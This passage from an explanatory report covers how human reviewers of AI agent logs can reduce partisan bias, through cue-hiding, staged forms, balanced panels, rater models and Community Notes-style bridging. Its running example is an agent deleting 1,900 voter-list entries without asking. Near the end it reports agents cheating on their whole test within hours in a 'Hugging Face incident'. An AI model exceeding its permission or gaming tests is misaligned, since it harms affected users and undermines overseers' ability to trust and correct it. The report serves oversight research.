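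The most serious drawback of hiding cues is that it can conceal discrimination. Suppose the voter list has 20,000 entries, half from neighborhoods that favor one party and half from neighborhoods that favor the other. If 1,520 of the 1,900 deletions fall in one half and 380 in the other, the agent removed 15.2% of the entries on one side and 3.8% on the other. A reviewer who can't see the neighborhoods would see only the total number of deletions and couldn't detect this difference.

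The agent could have caused that difference without using anyone's politics. Its matching rule flags people who share a surname, an initial and an address, so it would flag more people in areas where several generations live together. The people removed would still miss the mailing. Similarly, if nationality had been removed from the files in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a reviewer would have had trouble discovering that the algorithm used it.

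One remedy is to have a second person, who does not decide the verdict, compare the deletion rates. That person needs the information hidden from the first reviewer, so the organization should keep it. Hiding cues can also remove legitimate evidence, such as the staff member's work for a campaign.

### Revealing context in stages

Forensic scientists can reveal context later instead of hiding it permanently. A fingerprint examiner can mark the features of a crime scene print before seeing the suspect's print. An examiner who saw both together might read features of the suspect's print into a smudge too unclear to show them. Information about the suspect, such as a confession, can come later or stay hidden if the examiner never needs it.

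For the voter list, a reviewer could first read only the agent's settings and the request to tidy the list before Friday's mailing. The reviewer would then mark which actions these allowed without further approval: correcting postcodes, merging identical entries or deleting likely duplicates. The reviewer would see what the agent did only after marking these. This order would also keep knowledge of the damage from influencing the judgment about permission. Viewers of the Georgia police chase knew the outcome from the start, so it could have influenced their judgments.

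Staged review of agent logs is still a proposal, but related research suggests that the order in which people see information matters. In the confirmation-bias experiments on AI answers, people who read a model's answer and then searched for evidence became more confident even when the answer was wrong. Similar methods for courtroom video were also undeveloped in 2018, when Granot and colleagues reviewed the evidence and called for research toward rules and interventions for presenting video in court.

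A staged review would also produce useful data. Suppose 40% of reviewers from each party call the deletion a violation before they learn anything about the clerk. They then learn that the clerk is a Democrat, and the share rises to 52% among Republicans and falls to 38% among Democrats. The 14-point gap appeared after the disclosure, so something about the clerk's party caused it. As in a cue-swap test, the gap could reflect bias or a reasonable use of party as evidence.

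Staging takes more time, and someone has to decide what counts as context. Reviewers can also find it hard to give up their first answer. If the staff member had approved the deletions in an earlier session, a reviewer who had already answered "not permitted" might discount that approval. For a famous incident such as the Hugging Face intrusion, staging would achieve little because reviewers already know who was involved and what happened.

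### Recording facts before giving a verdict

A form can require reviewers to describe what happened, citing a step number from the log for each claim, before they judge whether it was a violation. People who already disapprove of someone may be more inclined to see that person's act as deliberate, and asking for the facts first makes this less likely. The step numbers let a colleague check each claim in seconds. They also direct reviewers to specific lines. This may be safer than telling reviewers to look harder, because closer attention widened disagreement in some of the eye-tracking experiments.

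This design is also a proposal for agent logs, and two experiments suggest limits on what it could catch. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to evaluate men and women for jobs associated with one gender, such as police chief. Participants agreed about the applicants' strengths but changed their view of what the job required to match whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred gender had. A facts-first form would have recorded the agreement about the applicants and missed the discrimination.

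Spamann and Klöhn's experiment shows a similar problem with written reasons. In explaining their decisions, the sitting judges discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on the outcome, but not the defendants' characteristics, which had affected it. A reviewer explaining a verdict on an agent could likewise cite all the right steps and still leave out the clerk's party.

The form could also create a bias of its own. When people checking an AI's figures had to correct every error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. If reviewers have to cite steps only when they report a violation, "no violation" becomes the easier answer. The form should require the same support for either answer.

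Reviewers may also cite the agent's own account as proof, so the form should ask separately about the commands the agent ran and the statements it made.

### Writing the rule before seeing the case

Reviewers who agree on the facts can still be biased if they can change the standard after they know whom it will hurt. Writing the standard first leaves them less room to do this. In *Constructed Criteria*, participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender did not discriminate.

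That result now looks less secure. For *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, ran a much larger version of the hiring research and did not find the original discrimination. Male evaluators slightly favored women, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference. Of the 194 researchers who made forecasts, 184 had expected men to discriminate against women. The team did not repeat the commitment test, but that test is weak evidence that commitment reduces discrimination if the discrimination doesn't reliably occur.

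Better support comes from a 2019 study by Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed. Parents and people who planned to have children read about two studies comparing home care with day care, one that assigned children at random and one that used statistical matching. Participants tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs about child care. This bias disappeared when they had to say which method was more valid before seeing the results.

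The bias in Ebersole's study came from what people already believed. Participants who believed home care was better but used day care, or planned to, had a reason to hope day care was just as good, yet they judged the research by their beliefs. The study is therefore most relevant to a reviewer who expects one party's officials to misbehave. It is less certain whether early commitment would also restrain a reviewer who wants to protect their own side.

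Writing a rule in advance helps only if it settles the disputed point. Both laws in the 2016 study existed before anyone read the cases, but the public still divided over what "debris" and "knowingly" meant. A rule that an agent "must not exceed its permission" would not settle the voter-list dispute. A more useful rule would require an agent to ask before deleting records the user has not specifically identified, because the agent would have broken it whether or not the entries were duplicates.

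Precise rules can count trivial acts as violations, as when a test of coding agents penalized edits to comments. A requirement to ask before every deletion would also produce more requests, which users may approve without reading. Whoever writes the rule still has to choose between values such as caution and convenience, but has the advantage of choosing before knowing which party's clerk will benefit.

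Reviewers need a way to object when a rule gives an absurd result. They could record the verdict the rule requires and separately propose a change for future cases. Letting them rewrite the rule during a review would restore the discretion that writing it in advance was supposed to remove.

### A short form for the voter-list case

The form below combines the four designs and keeps permission, action, inferred aim and verdict separate. No experiment using agent logs directly supports any of its parts, so "tested elsewhere" means tested on other tasks.

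| Part | What the reviewer sees | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The written rule, before the case | Is any wording unclear? | Early commitment tested elsewhere |
| Permission | The user's request and the agent's settings | What could the agent do without asking? | Proposal |
| Action | Commands and results, with identity cues hidden | What changed, and did the agent ask first? Give step numbers. | Hiding cues tested elsewhere; step numbers are a proposal |
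| Inferred aim | The agent's notes as well | What best explains the action, and how sure are you? | Proposal |
| Verdict | All of the above | Did the action break the rule? | Proposal |
| Separate check | Who was affected, seen by a second person | Did the harm fall unevenly? | Proposal |

For the voter list, a reviewer might write under "permission" that the agent was allowed to merge identical entries but the request was unclear about likely duplicates. Under "action", the reviewer would record that the agent, without asking, deleted 1,900 entries that matched on surname, first initial and address. The log doesn't show whether these were real duplicates, so the form needs a "cannot tell" option. Without one, reviewers would have to guess, and a guess can easily favor their own side.

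The reviewer sees the commands before the agent's notes, so the word "duplicates" can't influence the description of what changed. Under "inferred aim", the reviewer might write that the agent was probably removing duplicates, with moderate confidence because the main evidence is the agent's own note. Under the stricter rule, the verdict would be a violation whatever the agent's aim. If the rule made intent relevant, the verdict would have to reflect the reviewer's uncertainty about the aim.

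Two reviewers who reach different verdicts can compare their forms to see where they disagreed. If one wrongly wrote that the agent asked first, they can use the log to correct the mistake. If they disagree about what "tidy" allowed, the rule needs clearer wording.

An organization could test the form by giving it to half of the reviewers in a cue-swap test and an ordinary form to the other half. The test would need 12,544 people, the same number as the comparison between an agent and an office worker, to have a good chance of detecting that the form had removed a 10-point identity effect. If the form only halved the effect, the test would need about 50,000.

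A simpler first test would use only questions whose answers are in the log, such as whether the agent asked. Researchers could count the wrong answers on each form to see whether the new one reduced them. This would measure noise rather than bias, but it would show whether the extra work improved accuracy at all. The new form is too slow for approval requests that interrupt a user all day. It is better suited to incident reviews and to log samples that people rate for training.

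## Choosing panels and combining their judgments

Organizations often give the same log to several people and combine their answers, usually by majority vote. Voting cancels out random errors, but it can widen the difference between two groups that lean toward opposite answers.

### How a majority vote can widen a gap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of group A and 30% of group B would flag the voter-list deletion as a violation. If one person reviews the log, the chance of a flag differs by 50 points depending on that person's group. On a panel of three, a majority flags the deletion if all three members do or if exactly two do. If each member has the same chance p of flagging it and they judge independently:

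chance of a majority = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For three people from group A, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%. For three from group B, it is 0.027 + 0.189 = 21.6%. The gap has grown from 50 percentage points to 68, although the individual judgments have not changed.

A panel of two As and one B flags the deletion if both As flag it (probability 0.64), or if exactly one A and the B flag it (0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096).

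| Panel | Chance that a majority flags the deletion |
|---|---|
| Three As | 89.6% |
| Two As, one B | 73.6% |
| One A, two Bs | 42.6% |
| Three Bs | 21.6% |

If an organization draws its panels at random from a large pool with equal numbers of As and Bs, about 57% of panels will flag the deletion. But the chance of a flag depends heavily on who is on the panel, and a quarter of the panels will contain only one group.

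Larger panels make this worse if all the members come from one group. Eleven As would flag the deletion 98.8% of the time and eleven Bs 7.8% of the time. As a panel grows, majority voting pushes any probability above one half toward one and any probability below one half toward zero. This makes larger panels more reliable when most people are right.

The gap widens here because the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. If 90% of As and 70% of Bs would flag an action, the gap shrinks from 20 points for one reviewer to about 19 for a panel of three and 8 for a panel of eleven. The formula also applies only if panel members judge independently. People who follow the same news or talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, so the results for a real panel of three would be closer to those for a single reviewer than the table shows.

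### Balanced panels and the problem with quotas

A stratified panel has a fixed number of seats for each group instead of leaving the mix to chance. With two As and two Bs, a majority would flag the voter-list deletion 36% of the time and clear it 19% of the time, and the panel would tie the other 45% of the time. In most of those ties, both As flag the deletion and neither B does. A fifth member would break the tie, but usually in favor of their own group.

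Organizations that want an estimate rather than a verdict can average each group's judgments separately and then combine the averages. Suppose eight members of group A and two members of group B review the log. Pooling all ten would give an expected flag rate of 70%, while weighting the groups equally would give 55%. But weighting can't make up for having too few reviewers from one group. With only two members, the estimate of group B's flag rate would have a standard error of about 32 percentage points.

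*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which small, politically balanced groups of paid online workers rated the accuracy of news headlines. The groups' ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. This is encouraging for questions of fact, but a headline is much easier to check than an agent log with several hundred steps.

A common objection to quotas is that they treat people as representatives of their group, even though one member's judgment can differ from most of the group's. Organizations can reduce this problem by including at least two or three people from each group and asking each person how they read the log, not how their group would.

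Whoever assembles the panel also has to decide which groups to balance. Political party is an obvious choice for the voter list, but attitudes to AI may matter more when the dispute is about the company that built the agent. Balancing several traits at once quickly becomes impractical. Two parties, three levels of trust in AI and two professional backgrounds make 12 combinations, so a panel with two people from each would need 24 reviewers.

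### Models that predict individual raters

A developer with thousands of ratings can estimate how people would have rated items they never saw. Some older methods would be a poor choice for this. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of models, dating back to 1979, that assume every item has one true label and estimate how often each rater gets it wrong. If most raters are As, such a model could classify a consistent B as unreliable and give that person's answers less weight.

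*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead modeled each rater separately. It used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The system converts the comment, the rater's identity and the rater's demographic groups into lists of numbers. A neural network then combines the lists to predict the rating the person would give.

To get a verdict, a developer allots seats on an imaginary jury, for example six to liberals and six to conservatives. The software fills the seats with raters chosen at random from each group and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages. It also shows how the jurors split and how often other juries with the same makeup reached a different verdict.

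On new comments, a standard classifier with no information about the raters predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about each individual reduced it to 0.61. The individual information reduced the error about twice as much as the group labels did, which supports the objection to treating people as representatives of their groups.

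Gordon and colleagues also asked content moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they analyzed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters and changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury affects the classifications, but not that the new ones were better, since the comments had no agreed correct answer.

The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the voter-list example, a jury of six As and six Bs would cast an expected 6.6 of its 12 votes for a violation. Replacing one A with a B lowers that to 6.1, and replacing two lowers it to 5.6, which is less than half. Anyone acting on the verdict should know that it is fragile enough for a change of two seats to reverse it.

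*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* describes a 2025 model that gives demographic groups a larger role. It contains several small networks called "experts", as many as there are demographic groups in the data. For each rating, another component called a gate scores the experts using the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. The model keeps the two or three experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

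combined output = sum of (gate weight × expert's output)

A final step turns this combined output into a predicted rating. Training encourages the experts to differ, and some come to specialize in particular groups, although no expert is assigned to a group such as women or older people.

The model beat an updated version of Jury Learning for every demographic group on the toxicity comments. On the DICES chatbot safety ratings, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned language model outperformed it. This type of model therefore seems most useful when groups differ in their ratings and each has supplied many. The paper warns that the design may "unintentionally essentialize identity".

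Developers who lack raters from some group can have a language model imitate them, but the paper recommends never using the imitated ratings as substitutes for diverse human judgments. In its tests, the imitated ratings matched human ratings moderately well, and adding them to the training data helped on some datasets but not on ratings of how doctors talk to patients.

None of these results came from agent logs. Gordon and colleagues' model read at most 128 tokens of text, roughly a paragraph, but some logs run to hundreds of steps. The model also needs many ratings from people whose groups are known, and the studies of agent logs described earlier did not report their judges' politics.

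### Rewarding agreement between opposed raters

Bridging methods give extra credit to judgments supported by people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes (originally Birdwatch) on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The system uses raters' past ratings to infer who tends to disagree with whom, without asking about their politics.

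Wojcik and colleagues, who developed the method at Twitter, predict each rating with this equation:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, roughly how generous raters are in general. The rater intercept iᵤ measures how lenient this rater is, and the note intercept iₙ measures how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ are positions on a single axis of disagreement. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

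Software chooses the values that make the predictions as accurate as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. The model therefore attributes ratings to raters taking sides where it can, and raises the note intercept only for support that sides can't explain.

For example, suppose 100 people rate a note, and each is at either +1 or −1 on the line of disagreement. They are all equally lenient, and without information about the note, the model would predict a rating of 0.5 from each of them.

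| Who rated the note | Share rating it helpful | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people from each side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90 from one side "helpful", 10 from the other "not helpful" | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 from one side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

In the first row, only the intercept can explain the ratings, because it can raise the prediction for both sides. A factor would raise it for one side and lower it for the other. In the second row, the factor explains the ratings entirely.

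In the third row, the intercept and the factor could each explain the ratings, because nobody from the other side rated the note. The two must add up to 0.5, and the total penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept, which is the ratio of the penalty weights (0.15 to 0.03). A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, so only the first note qualifies. Under Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", all three would have qualified.

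The table leaves out a pull toward zero that matters when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty currently works like adding about nine imaginary neutral ratings to every note:

note intercept = average unexplained support × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings. A note with the same support as the one in the first row would need about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Requiring more ratings protects against publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ones, but it also delays publication.

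### How accurate and complete the results are

Wojcik and colleagues tested the bridging method in surveys of Twitter users. In one wave, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In the next wave, the reduction for bridging notes was 26%. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful.

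Those surveys measured persuasion and perceived helpfulness rather than accuracy. On accuracy, Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be correct, but vaccine notes are only a small part of the system.

*Fact-check?* (2026) compares notes with the verdicts of Grok, X's chatbot, on 19,042 posts. Contributors wrote notes criticizing 10.0% of the posts Grok judged true and 25.4% of those it judged false. X displayed at least one such note on 15.5% of the criticized posts in the first group and 27.5% in the second, so about 1.6% of all posts judged true and 7.0% of those judged false ended up with a displayed note. Grok may have been wrong about some posts, and 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts it judged true added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Even so, agreement between opposing sides does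 not prove that a note is right.

Coverage is a bigger weakness. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that the system had missed 93.1% of false election claims (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Meta has adopted a similar system, and Mantzarlis reports that its notes covered 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026).

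Coverage is lowest on the subjects that divide people most. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), an analysis of 212.9 million ratings, found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. This is partly by design, since the method withholds notes that only one side supports. But some notes go unpublished because they get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every main condition except the threshold and found that a third would have reached it with more ratings like those they already had.

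A single line of disagreement can also be too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns in its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that the approach could push minority views aside and publish misleading notes that majority groups agree on.

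The same problem could affect agent logs, because people's attitudes to AI don't follow party lines closely. If raters divided mainly over whether they trusted AI, the software would favor findings that both groups supported. Those findings could still have the backing of only one political party.

An organization could use bridging in an incident review by asking people to rate proposed findings, such as "the request did not authorize deleting likely duplicates". It would need a large pool of raters, since the original system required at least ten ratings from each person and five for each note. It would also have to treat a finding that fails to bridge as unresolved. Otherwise, the review would clear an agent that harmed only one party's voters whenever the other party's supporters refused to see a violation.

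### Discussion before a verdict

Panel members can also talk before they decide. Most experiments on mixed groups concern writing or opinions rather than reviews of AI actions. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) cites a study in which pairs wrote more helpful notes than people working alone. Politically mixed pairs did especially well on posts with a Republican slant.

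Their own experiment used GPT-4 in place of a human partner. They asked 893 Democrats and Republicans to write a note about a political post, gave them supportive, neutral or argumentative feedback from the model, and asked them to revise the note. Another 1,354 people rated the notes. Writers were less likely to use argumentative feedback than supportive feedback. Among writers who engaged with their feedback, those who received argumentative feedback were the most likely to improve their notes. However, writers chose how much to engage, so the more careful ones may have improved their notes anyway.

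Discussion can also drive groups apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, describes an experiment in which residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed issues such as climate change in small groups from their own city. Most groups became more extreme, and the two cities ended up further apart. Because the groups were like-minded, the result is a reason to be wary of panels drawn from one side, not of mixed panels.

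A different problem with mixed panels is that the minority may give in without being persuaded. On a panel of two As and one B, there is a 45% chance that both As would flag the voter-list deletion and the B would not (0.64 × 0.70). If the B then goes along with the others, the verdict stays the same but the 2–1 split becomes a unanimous finding, and readers would think the panel had agreed from the start.

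Panels can guard against this by having members record their answers privately before and after the discussion. Members who change their answer should cite the step in the log that persuaded them. The panel can also discuss the wording of the rule before it sees the case, since Gao and colleagues' coders agreed more after clarifying their definitions.

### Reporting the split

An organization doesn't have to reduce a divided panel to one label. It can report how each group answered each question, as in this invented result for the voter list:

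| Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent ask first? | 0 of 3 said yes | 0 of 3 said yes |
| Did "tidy" cover deletions? | 0 of 3 said yes | 3 of 3 said yes |
| Was the deletion a violation? | 3 of 3 said yes | 1 of 3 said yes |

The panel agreed about what happened but disagreed about whether it was allowed. A single verdict of "violation, by 4 votes to 2" would hide that from readers. What happened should be established from the log rather than by a vote.

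A small panel can split perfectly along group lines by chance. If three people from group A and three from group B each had a 50% chance of saying yes, all three As would disagree with all three Bs in about 3% of cases (2 × 0.5⁶). An organization that reviewed 100 logs this way should expect about three perfect splits by chance alone. A pattern that recurs across many logs is much better evidence of a group difference than one perfect split.

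Disagreement between raters is useful in training data too. If 55% of raters prefer one answer, a model trained on that percentage learns that the answers were close, which a majority label would leave out. But 55% could mean that both groups were almost evenly divided or that they preferred opposite answers, so developers should also keep the individual ratings.

Disagreement among AI judges can also help decide which cases people should see. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, Wawer and Chudziak told five copies of an AI model to emphasize different values, such as preventing harm or free expression, and had them judge the same 600 social media comments. When the copies disagreed about a comment, human ratings of it also tended to vary more. But the copies disagreed on 446 of the 600 comments, so sending all of those to a person would have saved little work. Wawer and Chudziak had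 deliberately included many contested comments, and the copies might disagree less often on an ordinary set.

### Training data, incident findings and live approval

The best method depends mainly on how many ratings an organization can collect and how long it can wait. These recommendations are based on evidence from other tasks because nobody has compared the methods on agent logs.

| Use | Suggested method | Main reason |
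|---|---|---|
| Training data | Stratified raters, with individual ratings kept; models of individual raters if there is enough data | There are many items, and no single one is urgent |
| Incident findings | A balanced panel that answers privately, discusses and reports its split | There are few cases, and readers need to see the reasons for disagreement |
| Live approval | One reviewer or an automated check that can pause the agent | Waiting for a panel could allow the harm to happen |

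Stratifying raters matters for training data because the mix of raters can reverse which actions a reward model scores higher. Developers could also use bridging scores as the training signal, which would favor actions that opposing groups both accept. This would give each group something close to a veto, so an agent might learn to avoid any action that either side disliked. Whether that is desirable is a value judgment, which developers should make openly.

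An incident review can take days, which leaves time for a panel and for a form that records the facts separately from the verdict. Six people, three from each side, are enough to reveal a sharp division but not to estimate what the public thinks. If the panel can't agree on whether "tidy" covered deletions, the organization can publish how the panel split.

These methods are too slow for live approval. According to Greenblatt, the agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way to cheat on their whole test within four hours, while a community note takes about a day to appear. For a serious action, the safest arrangement is to make the agent easy to stop and let a panel decide later whether it may continue. Suppose one A and one B see the request to delete 1,900 voters, and either can pause it. The chance of a pause is 1 − (0.20 × 0.70) = 86%. If both had to agree to pause it, the chance would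 be 24%.

Letting either reviewer pause an action produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently stops 10% of harmless actions, the pair stops 19% of them. That rate is reasonable for deletions that are hard to undo, but not for every command in a coding session, where users already approve nearly everything. Reviewers could also use pauses to hold up agents that work for the other party. To check for this, the organization could compare how often each group pauses similar requests from each party's offices, and have a balanced panel review a sample of the pauses.
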